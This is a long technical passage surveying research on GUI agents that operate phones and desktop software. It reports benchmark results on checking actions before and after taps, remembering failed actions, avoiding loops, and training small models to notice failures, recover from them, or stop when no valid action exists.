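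Going back often works. In tests of PrecogUI on three sets of long tasks, the agent started a recovery in 12% to 19% of runs, and 70% to 73% of those runs resumed successfully. Between 1.8% and 2.7% of all runs had to restart from the beginning. Outside a test, restarting can't undo some actions, such as sending a message.

### How often are the verdicts wrong?

A checker can reject an action that worked (a false alarm) or accept one that failed (a miss). Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms, because most actions succeed. Suppose 90 out of 100 actions work and the checker judges 90% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9 of the 10 failures but also reject 9 of the 90 successes, so half of its alarms will be false.

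Researchers seldom publish both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for checks made after an action. Agent-SAMA (Guo et al.), D-Artemis (Mi et al.) and EcoAgent (Yi et al.) report neither. Ma et al. labelled the verdicts in GUI-Owl-32B's desktop runs by hand and found that Evidence-First Reflection improved accuracy by 7.1%, but that figure combines false alarms with misses. They also found that the agent completed more tasks in the categories where its checker was more accurate (correlation 0.86). More accurate checking may have caused this, but some categories could simply be easier both to complete and to check.

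Li and colleagues compared MobileUse's results on whole AndroidWorld tasks with and without its checks. With the checks, the agent completed 18 tasks it had previously failed, or 30.5% of the failures, but it failed 7.0% of the tasks it had previously completed. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so these percentages imply 59 failures and 57 successes without the checks, and a net gain of 14 tasks with them (18 gained and 4 lost). These percentages aren't error rates for individual verdicts, because an agent can recover from a false alarm or fail a task despite a correct verdict.

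D-Artemis partly guards against wrong verdicts. When the check reports a problem, the prompt for the next action allows the main model to ignore the feedback if it disagrees. This limits the damage from false alarms but also lets the model dismiss correct warnings.

### What happens when researchers remove the check?

The next table shows the experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of a check made after an action. Most AndroidWorld tasks use one app, while most Mobile-Eval-E tasks and all SPA-Bench tasks require several.

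| Agent and model | Test | Success without | Success with | What the comparison changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileUse, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 49.5% | 55.2% | Check after each action |
| D-Artemis, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 35.0% | 38.8% | Check added to the model alone |
| D-Artemis, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 52.2% | 68.1% | Check removed from the full system |
| EcoAgent, GPT-4o with ShowUI | AndroidWorld | 15.5% | 25.6% | Check and replanning together |
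| EcoAgent, GPT-4o with OS-Atlas | AndroidWorld | 19.0% | 27.6% | Check and replanning together |
| Agent-SAMA, GPT-4o | Mobile-Eval-E | 72% | 84% | Conditions before and after each step |
| Agent-SAMA, GPT-4o | SPA-Bench | 70% | 80% | Conditions before and after each step |

MobileUse provides the clearest result, a gain of six or seven completed tasks out of 116. Its check on the last few steps added about one more, and a final check on whether the agent had finished added about three.

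In D-Artemis, the same check added 3.8 points on its own and 15.9 points as part of the full system. Mi and colleagues conclude that the parts reinforce one another. One possible reason is that a model told its tap missed may miss again, while the full system can correct its aim. A check's benefit therefore depends on whether the agent can act on the result.

The EcoAgent experiments can't separate the effect of the check from that of the replanning that follows it. That may not matter much in practice, because a check would be of little use without a new plan. Agent-SAMA's results rest on very few tasks. Removing the conditions made a difference of three tasks out of 25 in Mobile-Eval-E and two out of 20 in SPA-Bench, the smallest effect of the four components tested. Removing the planner cut the success rate on Mobile-Eval-E from 84% to 52%.

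Guo and colleagues also compared the full Agent-SAMA system with Mobile-Agent-E+Evo, an earlier agent with long-term memory, running both on the same model. On Mobile-Eval-E, Agent-SAMA made 32 errors and recovered from 71.9% of them, while the earlier agent made 49 and recovered from 67.3%. That leaves about 9 unrecovered errors against 16, and most of the improvement comes from making fewer errors. On SPA-Bench, the error counts were closer (63 and 70), but the recovery rates were further apart (66.7% and 52.9%). Agent-SAMA also plans differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much its checking contributed.

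On AndroidLab, 81.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's operations changed the screen when it worked alone, compared with 88.5% when it ran inside MobileUse. Its task success rate rose from 17.5% to 44.2%. MobileUse also explores apps in advance and keeps a summary of its progress, so the gains can't all be attributed to its checks. A high share of operations that change the screen doesn't guarantee success. A version of Qwen2-7B trained for phone tasks changed the screen with 92.5% of its operations but completed only 19.6% of the tasks.

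### Checking before the tap

A check after an action may detect harm, such as a message sent to the wrong person, but it can't prevent or undo it. Mi and colleagues note that many checks return only "success" or "failure", which doesn't help the agent correct its reasoning and can lead to repeated failures. A model that judges its own work may also misread the result because of whatever made it choose the wrong button. Developers can train a model specifically to verify actions, as VeriGUI's developers did, but even a more accurate check happens only after the action.

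D-Artemis also checks each action before the phone executes it. It draws the proposed action on the screenshot, using a red circle for a tap. A trained seven-billion-parameter model then judges whether the action matches the agent's stated reasoning. If it doesn't, a larger model diagnoses the problem and proposes a correction. In one case, the agent was trying to save a note in the Markor app but aimed its tap at (921, 227), on a neighbouring element. The larger model moved the tap to the Save icon at (825, 200).

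Mi and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter model on 450 actions, of which 271 were valid and 179 were not. It was right in 91.0% of cases and rejected only 3 valid actions, so it must have accepted nearly 40 invalid ones, or about one in five. The check takes about 0.4 seconds, and the corrector takes another 2.1 seconds when needed. When given all 179 invalid actions, the corrector fixed 92.7% of them. If it does equally well on those that the first model catches, the two together would fix about 73% of all invalid actions.

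In the D-Artemis ablation, removing the check before the action lowered the success rate from 68.1% to 44.0%, while removing the check after the action lowered it to 52.2%. This is the most direct comparison of the two checks, and the early one made the larger difference. But the training examples for the early check came from the same model's runs in AndroidWorld, which was also the test environment, so its advantage might be smaller in unfamiliar apps.

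This kind of check mainly catches an action that doesn't match the agent's intention. If the agent means to tap Download and aims at the centre of the Download button, the two match. The people who labelled the training data were told to reject non-interactive targets, so the model might reject a greyed-out button. It can't recognise a disabled button that looks normal, because its only view of the app is the screenshot.

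PrecogUI instead uses a model to predict, before the agent acts, the layout that each candidate action would produce. It ranks the candidates by how much the layout would change and excludes any that seem likely to cause a serious problem, such as a blank screen. If the model correctly predicts that tapping Download would change nothing, the tap scores 0 and the agent tries something else first. But tapping the heart also leaves the layout unchanged, so the same rule would discourage a tap that works. The predictions are also imperfect, with an F1 score of 83.2% for matching the elements on the real next screen.

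Kang and colleagues tested PrecogUI on long tasks in 34 apps, with and without disturbances such as pop-ups and frozen screens. They added its components one at a time.

| Components | Success without disturbances | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 70.9% | 41.5% |
| Memory of earlier problems and successes added | 74.8% | 52.1% |
| Prediction before the action added | 77.1% | 61.8% |
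| Check after the action and recovery added | 79.2% | 68.4% |

Prediction added 9.7 points with disturbances but only 2.3 without them, and checking afterwards added 6.6 and 2.1. Both helped much more when the app behaved unpredictably. Checking afterwards helped even with prediction already in place, although the order in which the researchers added the components may have affected how much each one appeared to contribute.

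Neither stage of PrecogUI decides whether an action is safe to take. A purchase can go as predicted even if the user didn't want it. Kang and colleagues left purchases and outgoing messages out of their tests and recommend that a deployed agent ask the user to confirm such actions first.

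## Does remembering failed actions stop an agent from repeating them?

Remembering failed actions only partly stops an agent from repeating them. If the agent's software deletes a failed action from the model's choices, the model can't pick it again. If the action only appears in the model's history, the model usually picks a different one, but that is often wrong too. In a 2026 test, GPT-5.1 repeated a failed action in 11.0% of cases and chose the right one in only 21.9%. A record of failures can also cause errors, by blocking a button that has started to work or by filling the prompt with mistakes that the model then imitates.

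### What to record

A failed-action memory is a list of actions that didn't work. An entry for the disabled Download button, D, might contain:

- Screen: the album page, with the user signed out
- Widget: the Download button
- Action: tap
- Outcome: no change
- Suspected reason: the app requires the user to sign in

The recorded outcome comes from one of the checks in the previous section, so if the check is wrong, the record is too. In *ProBench* (2025), a test of agents that operate interfaces, agents kept tapping a search box that they had already selected, because the screen looked almost the same before and after the first tap. A program could easily record that first tap as a failure, and the agent might then look for another search box when it only needed to type.

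In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) extract two kinds of entry from an agent's earlier runs. A "lesson" pairs an action that failed on a screen with the action that later succeeded there. A "state fact" is a condition that must hold before an action can work. Their program finds these conditions by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. For Download, the lesson would be "tap Sign in instead" and the state fact would be "sign in before tapping Download". The state fact is more useful here because the agent also learns from it that Download will work later.

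### Advice or a ban?

The software can show the model its record of failed actions as advice, or it can remove those actions from the list of choices. *LLM-Explorer* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes the second approach while exploring apps to find out what they contain. It labels each action as unexplored, explored or, if the screen stays the same, ineffective. When it looks for something new to try, it picks at random from the unexplored actions, so it doesn't repeat one that had no effect.

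Excluding failed actions suits exploration, where retrying a button that did nothing reveals little, but an agent with a task to finish may need that button later. RecAgent, which a later section covers, also excludes failed choices.

A ban is easy to enforce when the agent picks actions from a numbered list, but harder when it taps screen coordinates, because the program must decide which taps count as the same. For their measurements, Wu and colleagues treat two taps as the same if they hit the same element or land within 2% of the screen's diagonal of each other, which is about 53 pixels on the 1080 by 2400 example screen. Taps at (200, 1070) and (900, 1070) both hit Download but are 700 pixels apart. Without a UI tree, the program would count them as different actions, and the agent could tap many points on the dead button before the ban covered all of it.

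Advice is more flexible because a model can override an old warning if it detects that the user has signed in, but it can also ignore a correct one. When Wu and colleagues replayed steps with and without a lesson in the prompt, the lesson changed the model's action in 48% of cases. In many of the other 52%, the model may already have chosen a good action without the lesson.

### When are two screens the same?

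The record of a failed action must include the screen where it failed. If tapping "OK" fails on one incomplete form, banning "OK" everywhere would stop the agent from closing dialogs that require it. But phone screens change constantly, so the program needs a rule for recognising one it has seen before.

On real Android apps, Wu and colleagues describe a screen by its visible elements, using each one's type, identifier and text, along with the name of the app and page. They then calculate how much two screens, x and y, have in common:

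J(x, y) = (number of items on both screens) / (number of items on either screen)

A score of at least 0.9 counts as an exact match, and a score from 0.5 up to 0.9 counts as a relaxed match. The program includes at most five notes in the prompt, with exact matches first.

Seven of the eight widgets on the example screen are marked visible. If the banner's advertisement changes its wording, the two versions share six of eight distinct items, counting only the widgets. J is then 0.75, a relaxed match, which would weaken a warning that still applies. If instead the user signs in and the only change is that Download becomes enabled, J is 1 because the description doesn't include the enabled attribute, so an outdated warning would stay at full strength. Adding that attribute would help with the second problem, and the first matters less on a screen with many elements.

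LLM-Explorer treats two screens as the same if their elements differ only in properties that often change, such as text, selection and scroll position. It therefore ignores changes in an advertisement's wording, but it also ignores a label changing from "Download" to "Downloaded", so it could mark a working button as ineffective. Zhao and colleagues found this rule more effective than asking a language model whether two screens served the same purpose. The rule still fails when one unusual element makes a screen look new.

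The notes are much more useful when the program chooses them by matching the screen. Wu and colleagues tested this on MobileGym, a simulated phone with 20 apps, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters. State facts raised the success rate by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the program chose them by screen, but by only 1.6 points when it chose them by the wording of the task alone.

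MobileGym lets the program read an app's internal state, which a real phone usually doesn't allow. But when the researchers used only the visible elements, the gain fell by just 0.7 points.

### When should an entry expire?

That depends on why the action failed.

| Reason for the failure | When to try again |
|---|---|
| The user must sign in | After the user signs in |
| A pop-up covers the button | After the pop-up closes |
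| The page or network is slow | After a short wait |
| The tap missed the button | Immediately, at a corrected position |
| The button is broken | Not during this task |

If Download fails because the user isn't signed in, a permanent ban on tapping it would be correct until the user signs in, but would then block a tap the task needs. If the tap failed because the network was slow, the agent should usually try again.

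*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) includes a sensible rule in its prompt for a model that predicts the effects of actions on a computer. If an action has already failed, the model should predict that it will fail again unless the screen has changed in a way that removes the cause. The prompt's examples of such changes are a blocking dialog closing and the agent selecting a field. This rule would work well for the pop-up but badly for the slow network, because the screen may look the same when the connection recovers.

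Since the agent often doesn't know why an action failed, the software also needs a limit on retries. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a desktop agent whose prompt lists two or more identical attempts, or three views of the same screen, as signs of a loop. ProBench ends a run after five identical actions in a row.

Some published agents have no such limit. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) reports that the largest group of failures it studied, 31.0%, occurred where the software lacked safeguards against problems such as fruitless retries. One Windows agent kept typing into a field that had stopped responding. A web agent searching for "cakes" triggered a human-verification test, didn't recognise it, and kept taking redundant actions until it ran out of steps.

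### Do models repeat an action that has just failed?

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, built a test for this as part of their work on VeriGUI, an agent trained to check its own actions. Their Robustness Benchmark uses steps from AndroidControl's recorded phone tasks. In each case, the model gets a history ending in a wrong action and the result the agent expected, along with the screen from before that action. Nothing in the history indicates that the action failed, so the model has to work that out from the unchanged screen.

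The test produces two scores:

- The loop rate is the share of cases in which the model repeats the failed action.
- The recovery rate is the share in which it chooses the correct action from the recording.

The table gives the results for models without VeriGUI's training. The "other action" column is 100% minus both scores, assuming that no answer counted as both. The last column shows how often each model chose correctly in ordinary steps from the same dataset.

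| Model | Loop rate | Recovery rate | Other action | Correct in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 67.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 15.0% | 37.0% | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 41.1% | 47.7% |
| UI-S1-7B | 20.5% | 43.6% | 35.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| UI-R1-3B | 29.5% | 29.0% | 41.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 31.2% |
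| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.3% | 10.7% | 46.0% | 35.5% |

An agent that avoids repeating a failed action may still not find the right one. GPT-5.1 repeated itself least but had the second-lowest recovery rate, and in two thirds of cases it replaced one wrong action with another. A perfect memory of failed actions would reduce the loop rate to zero, but it would improve recovery only if the model's next choice were correct.

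For most of these models, the recovery rate is close to their accuracy in ordinary steps. GPT-5.1's low score therefore probably has little to do with the failed action. It chose the right type of action in 70.1% of ordinary steps but was much worse at giving the right position or text, which would also limit its recovery. The exception is OS-Atlas-7B, whose accuracy fell from 35.5% to 10.7% when the history contained a failed action. In those cases it chose the right type of action only 42.8% of the time, and when it did, it got the details right only a quarter of the time.

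The benchmark may underestimate how often agents get stuck. The failed actions were injected into the history, so the tested model might not have chosen them itself. When a model makes its own mistake, whatever prompted the action is still on the screen and may prompt it again. The test also covers only failures that leave the screen unchanged and looks only at the next action, so it doesn't measure how long a loop would last. Because none of the histories labelled the action as failed, the results don't show how much an explicit record would help.

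### What happens when an agent loses its memory?

Liu and colleagues removed or extended the memory of four agents and tested them on 40 tasks from MemGUI-Bench. The clearest results came from M3A, which normally keeps a summary of each step.

| M3A's memory | Tasks completed on the first attempt | Required information retained |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| Memory component removed | 2.5% | 0.0% |
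| Full conversation kept | 52.5% | 53.5% |

M3A completed 13 MemGUI-Bench tasks with its memory summaries, 1 without them, and 21 with the full conversation. This doesn't show that remembering failures helps, because without the summaries M3A lost its record of both its mistakes and the prices and other details that most of the tasks depend on. It would have failed most of them even if every tap had worked.

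An experiment with Agent-S2 tests this question somewhat more directly. This agent also has a long-term memory that carries lessons, including those from failures, from one attempt to the next. When Liu and colleagues removed only that memory, the share of tasks completed within three attempts fell from 45.0% (18 tasks) to 25.0% (10 tasks). However, the memory also stores methods that worked, so the lessons from failures may account for only part of the difference.

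Results on the same 40 tasks suggest that the form of the history also matters. In their later work on MemGUI-Agent, Liu and colleagues let the model decide what to summarise and which facts to keep, instead of adding a record of every step. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's first-attempt success rose from 5.0% to 40.0% on these tasks, and by 13.3 percentage points on all 128 tasks. Smaller models did worse when they managed their own history without training. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, fell from 12.5% to 7.5% on the 40 tasks.

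### Testing a record of failures on its own

Wu and colleagues' MobileGym experiments come closest to isolating the effect of such a record on a phone. They tested four types of note separately, including lessons and state facts, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Each type raised the average success rate by 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 17–22% depending on the model. Random notes from other apps lowered it by 1.6 points, so the benefit came from the notes' content and not just from a longer prompt.

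But a lesson also includes the action that worked, which may help more than the warning. The lessons also came from earlier runs, whereas an agent stuck on a new screen only has a record of what has failed so far. Wu and colleagues measured task completion, not how often the agent repeated failed actions.

Two experiments from earlier sections suggest that memory helps. GPT-4 did better in Android's Camera app when the prompt included a count of its earlier attempts, and PrecogUI improved when its developers added a memory of past problems and successes. Neither experiment tested a record of failures alone.

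Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *LongPuzzleBench*, but with puzzles in a web browser. In one game, the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes. A move that fills a hole without freeing a board uses up space, and once no holes are left, the level is impossible. The game shows no message when this happens and rejects further moves, much as a disabled button doesn't respond to taps.

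The researchers took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, and restarted each from the same board under three conditions: with no memory of the failed attempt, with its full history, or with a summary the model had written. No retry completed the level, and 79% ended in the same dead end as the original attempt. Retries with the full history reached that dead end at least as often as those with no memory. All 126 retries failed, including those from a repeat of the test that added two related models.

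The summaries suggest why. All 24 gave unregistered clicks or missing observations as the cause of the failure. None mentioned that the holes had run out, and 15 recommended continuing with the failed plan.

A correct explanation changed the model's behaviour much more. In a separate experiment, the researchers placed GPT-5.6-Sol at 24 dead ends. Without a hint, it recovered from 8, usually after trying other clicks first. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating that the board needed recovery, it recovered from 23. But after most of the successful restarts in these experiments, the model reached another dead end.

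These levels were too hard to solve with any kind of memory, and a puzzle that went wrong several moves ago is harder to diagnose than one dead button. But a phone agent could make the same mistake. If it records that its tap on Download missed, it will probably aim at Download again, whereas recording that the user must sign in gives it a reason to go elsewhere.

### Can a history of failures mislead the model?

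Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, including repeated errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with long sequences of very simple steps and found that mistakes in the history of earlier steps made new ones more likely. Telling models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent steps in the prompt considerably improved the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model.

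This may matter less for newer models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes this research and reports that larger models had the same weakness, but that it disappeared when models reasoned before answering. The research also used simple text exercises, such as keeping a running total, rather than taps on a screen. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, M3A did much better with its full conversation in the prompt, including its mistakes, although it might have done even better with the mistakes removed.

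Studies of agents that operate computers give mixed results. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) added full screenshots from memory to GPT-5.4-mini's prompts on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The share of runs in which the model misunderstood the state of the screen fell from 73.1% to 69.6%, but errors in locating the target became more common. A memory that tied the stored images to particular actions reduced both kinds of error.

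A stronger model doesn't necessarily recover better from its own mistakes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compared eleven models over 3,718 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed many tasks but had the lowest recovery score. This may be because strong models avoid the easy mistakes, so the ones they still make are harder to recover from.

Keeping only an agent's recent steps would remove bad examples from the prompt, but it would also remove the sign-in requirement for Download, along with any prices or names that the task requires. A short entry stored apart from the step-by-step history could preserve the sign-in requirement without showing the model five identical failed taps. None of these experiments compared such an entry with the full history of the same failures on a phone.

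## Can models be trained to notice and correct failed actions?

Training can make small models better at noticing and correcting failed actions, but the training examples have to include failures. In one 2026 experiment, training a three-billion-parameter model only on successful steps lowered its recovery rate from 35.0% to 29.7%. Adding failures to the examples and then using reinforcement learning raised the rate to 51.1%. However, the failures were artificial and always left the screen unchanged, and nobody has tested this training on the largest current models.

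### How VeriGUI checks its own actions

VeriGUI is the agent whose Robustness Benchmark supplied the loop and recovery rates in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues made it by training two existing models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write four things at every step:

- Thinking. The model reviews the last step, recalls the task and locates its next target. If the last step failed, it also diagnoses why.
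- Verification. It reports "SUCCESS" if the screen matches the effect it predicted one step earlier, and "NO_CHANGE" if not.
- Action. It gives the next tap, swipe or text entry.
- Expected effect. It predicts how the screen will change, which gives the next verification something to check.

Suppose VeriGUI taps the disabled Download button and predicts that a progress ring will appear. At the next step it finds no ring, so it should report "NO_CHANGE", suggest a reason and try something else. Agent-SAMA checks its predictions in a separate model call, whereas VeriGUI checks the last action and chooses the next one in a single answer, which saves a call but means the model evaluates its own work.

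### Making failures out of successes

Recorded phone tasks mostly show people taking correct actions, so they contain few failures for a model to learn from. Zhang and colleagues create failures the same way as the Robustness Benchmark's cases, by pairing the screen from before a correct action with a history that lists a different action as the agent's last step. The model should report that the listed action changed nothing and then take the correct action from the recording.

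GPT-4o generates the examples of wrong actions. About 30% are slightly misplaced taps, 25% are the wrong type of action (such as a long press instead of a tap), 20% target the wrong widget, 15% are waits when the agent should act, and 10% are taps on empty space. In one example, the user wants to hear a track called "Slipping into Relaxed Sleep". According to the history, the agent waited for the track to appear, but the screen still shows the search page. In the sample answer, the agent explains that the track won't load by itself and types its name into the search bar.

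In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate such answers. Successful steps make up 70% of the examples and failures 30%.

### Rewarding honest verdicts

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes six answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's score is:

R = R(action) + 0.5 × R(effect) + 0.5 × R(verdict)

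R(action) is +1 if the action matches the recorded one and −1 if it doesn't. R(effect) measures how closely the predicted effect matches a description by GPT-4o, and counts only if the action is correct. R(verdict) depends on what happened to the previous action:

| Previous action | Model reports success | Model reports no change |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | +1 | −0.5 |
| Failed | −2 | +1 |

Zhang and colleagues call the −0.5 error a "miss", because the model overlooks a success, and the −2 error a "hallucination", because the model reports a success that never happened. A hallucination does more harm because the agent builds later steps on it, whereas a miss often wastes only a step or two.

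The penalties make the model report failures more readily. If it assigns probability p to the action having failed, reporting success earns (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p on average, and reporting no change earns p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5. Reporting no change is therefore better when p is above one third. With equal penalties, the cutoff would be one half. The lower cutoff is riskier for actions the agent shouldn't repeat, such as tapping Send.

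Zhang and colleagues didn't test equal penalties, so their results don't show whether the asymmetry helps. They did test parts of the reward on the 3B model, where the action reward alone gave a recovery rate of 44.9%, slightly below the rate before reinforcement learning. Adding the verdict reward raised it to 48.1%, and adding the effect reward raised it to 51.1%.

### Why training on successes alone can backfire

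The main ablation shows what each stage contributed to the 3B model.

| Training | Loop rate | Recovery rate | Correct in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 35.0% | 31.2% |
| Successes only | 30.4% | 29.7% | 42.6% |
| 70% successes, 30% failures | 26.5% | 45.5% | 41.7% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 24.3% | 51.1% | 46.6% |

Training only on successes made the model much better at ordinary steps but worse at recovering from failed actions. This is probably because the last action had worked in every training example, so the model learned to continue as if it always had. A benchmark that tests only ordinary steps would miss the decline in recovery.

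The share of failures in the training data also matters. With 10% failures, recovery was 30.3%, hardly better than with none. With 50%, recovery was 45.4%, no better than with 30%, and accuracy on ordinary steps fell to 39.2%.

The training raised recovery rates more than it reduced looping. After both stages, the 3B model still repeated the failed action in almost a quarter of cases. The 7B model's recovery rate rose from 34.1% to 52.5%, and its loop rate fell from 23.5% to 15.6%. UI-TARS-7B, which had none of this training, looped slightly less often than the trained 7B model (13.4%).

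The test favours VeriGUI because the failures in it have the same form as those in the training data, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test's format.

### Live results and cost

On live AndroidWorld tasks, the 3B model's success rate rose from 6.1% to 12.6%. The 7B model's rose from 14.9% to 25.1%, or about 12 more tasks out of 116. On MiniWoB++, a set of live web tasks, the 7B model rose from 47.0% to 59.7%. Failures in live apps sometimes change the screen, so these gains suggest that the training helps beyond the cases it covered.

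But the live tests compare untrained models with fully trained ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't include the version trained only on successes, which had also become much better at ordinary steps, so practice with phone tasks could explain much of the live improvement. UI-S1-7B, a specialised model without VeriGUI's training, completed 22.7% of the AndroidWorld tasks, only about three fewer tasks than VeriGUI-7B.

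The extra writing makes each step longer, but the agent wastes fewer steps. The table gives averages over 50 recorded tasks.

| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76 | 847 | 12.1 |
| VeriGUI-3B | 111 | 896 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 | 724 | 11.3 |
| VeriGUI-7B | 117 | 712 | 14.6 |

The 3B model generated about 45% more text per step but only 6% more per task, and the 7B model generated slightly less per task than before. Tasks still took 26% longer with the 3B model and 29% longer with the 7B model.

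### When a failed action changes the screen

VeriGUI's main limitation is that both its training and the Robustness Benchmark assume a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes crashes, half-loaded pages and taps that open the wrong page. The ConClick tests, mostly on desktop software, suggest that many errors change the screen, since most misplaced clicks landed on another element.

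On the example screen, a tap meant for "More apps" opens an advertisement. VeriGUI can output only "SUCCESS" or "NO_CHANGE", and neither is correct here. It may still detect that the advertisement doesn't match its prediction. But the agent is always on the right page in its failure examples, so it isn't trained to get back from a wrong one.

Training on agents' real mistakes would avoid this problem. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on desktop computers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps at a time and then had it take over tasks after another agent had made a mistake.

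| Training data | Tasks completed after a mistake | Ordinary desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 10% replaced by people correcting human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 10% replaced by agents correcting agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% |

Agents' mistakes were much more useful for training than people's, probably because they resemble the mistakes the model will make. The mistakes GPT-4o invented in VeriGUI may be less useful than real ones, but neither study compared the two. Bu and colleagues also found that many real mistakes become apparent only several steps later, so checking the latest action would catch them too late.

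Too many correction examples can hurt performance. In a related test that used agents' own steps throughout, the model completed 21.4% of ordinary desktop tasks when corrections made up 10% of the data. At 30%, the share that worked best for VeriGUI, it completed 14.8%, fewer than with no corrections. Bu and colleagues suggest that too many corrections lead to pointless second-guessing. The best share probably depends on the kind of failure and the rest of the data.

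### Reasoning in a fixed order

A model can also learn to avoid some errors before it taps. Jin and colleagues, who created the HalluClear test, trained three models to reason in four steps based on a decision-making method called the OODA loop. One of their examples is a search for the best price on a product:

1. Observe. The model writes down the relevant details on the screen, such as a price of $209.00 and the condition "Used".
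2. Orient. It compares them with the task and with an offer it found earlier.
3. Decide. It plans to add the item to the cart.
4. Act. It gives the tap, checks that the tap matches the plan and summarises the step for later.

The last step, like D-Artemis's check before the tap, can catch a tap that contradicts the plan but can't detect when a button does nothing.

Training used only 9,000 examples, 3,000 for imitation and 6,000 for reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-MAX, wrote the reasoning for the imitation stage. The table gives each version's hallucination rate according to HalluClear's strongest judge.

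| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Imitation only | 39.2% | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Imitation with fixed-order reasoning | 29.3% | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| All three | 25.0% | 21.3% | 21.7% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary imitation training accounts for more than half of the total reduction. Fixed-order reasoning lowered the three models' rates by a further 7 to 11 percentage points, with or without reinforcement learning. In one case, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B tried to tap a nonexistent back arrow, while the trained version used the phone's built-in Back command.

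HalluClear uses recorded screens without live feedback, so none of the histories contained a failed action by the model. This may explain why imitating successful steps reduced errors in HalluClear but hurt recovery in the VeriGUI experiment. Such training can improve a model's choices after successful actions while making it less able to recover from failed ones.

### Teaching an agent to stop

Sometimes no available tap is right, such as when the user asks for a Shuffle button that the app doesn't have. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to go back, return to the home screen or end the task in these cases.

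Each "trap" is a recorded phone step in which the instruction was changed, or part of the screenshot was covered or painted over, so that the original action no longer made sense. The training set has 1,947 traps and 4,000 ordinary steps. As with VeriGUI, the model first learns to imitate good answers and is then trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing the right action accounts for 85% of the reward, and choosing an action that matches the model's stated reasoning accounts for 15%.

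| Training | Correct on traps | Correct in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| Without traps | 16.8% | 67.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with traps | 35.5% | 65.8% |
| Imitation only, with traps | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| Both stages, with traps | 80.2% | 65.6% |

Training without traps barely helped, which supports the idea that models learn to invent targets when every training example contains a valid one. It also shows that models don't learn when to stop by practicing ordinary steps. Most of the improvement came from imitation, because a model that almost never stops produces few good answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

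Hu and colleagues also addressed a weakness in this kind of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to each answer's "advantage":

A = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often with traps, where an answer is usually either right or wrong. During ordinary training, the share of answers with an advantage near 0 grew from 14% to 48%.

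Their solution adds an imaginary reward of 0 and another of 1 to every group. If all eight answers are right, the average is 0.9 and each answer is 0.1 above it, and if all eight are wrong, each is 0.1 below the average. Together with an adjustment for how much the rewards vary, this raised accuracy on traps from 78.3% to 80.2%, a small gain compared with the gain from the traps themselves.

Training an agent to stop may make it stop too often. After imitation learning, the model stopped or backed out unnecessarily on 10.4% of ordinary steps, up from 5.2%. Reinforcement learning brought the rate back down to 5.2%.

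The results were worse on unfamiliar data. Hu and colleagues trained the model on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another, then swapped the two. Accuracy on traps still rose, from 16.8% to 51.7% in one direction and from 7.5% to 76.7% in the other, but accuracy on ordinary steps fell from 61.5% to 50.7% and from 53.3% to 35.1%. In a new app, the trained agent could avoid tapping a missing button and still complete fewer tasks. The study used recorded screens, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. The training also wouldn't help with a disabled button that looks normal.

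### Does this still help larger models?

VeriGUI, HalluClear and Hu and colleagues' agent all use models of at most eight billion parameters. Bu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 desktop examples. When it took over a task five steps after a mistake, it completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 26.7% for their 7B model and 25.9% for OpenCUA-32B, another open agent. But they didn't train a 32B version without corrections, so it isn't clear how much the corrections helped at that size.

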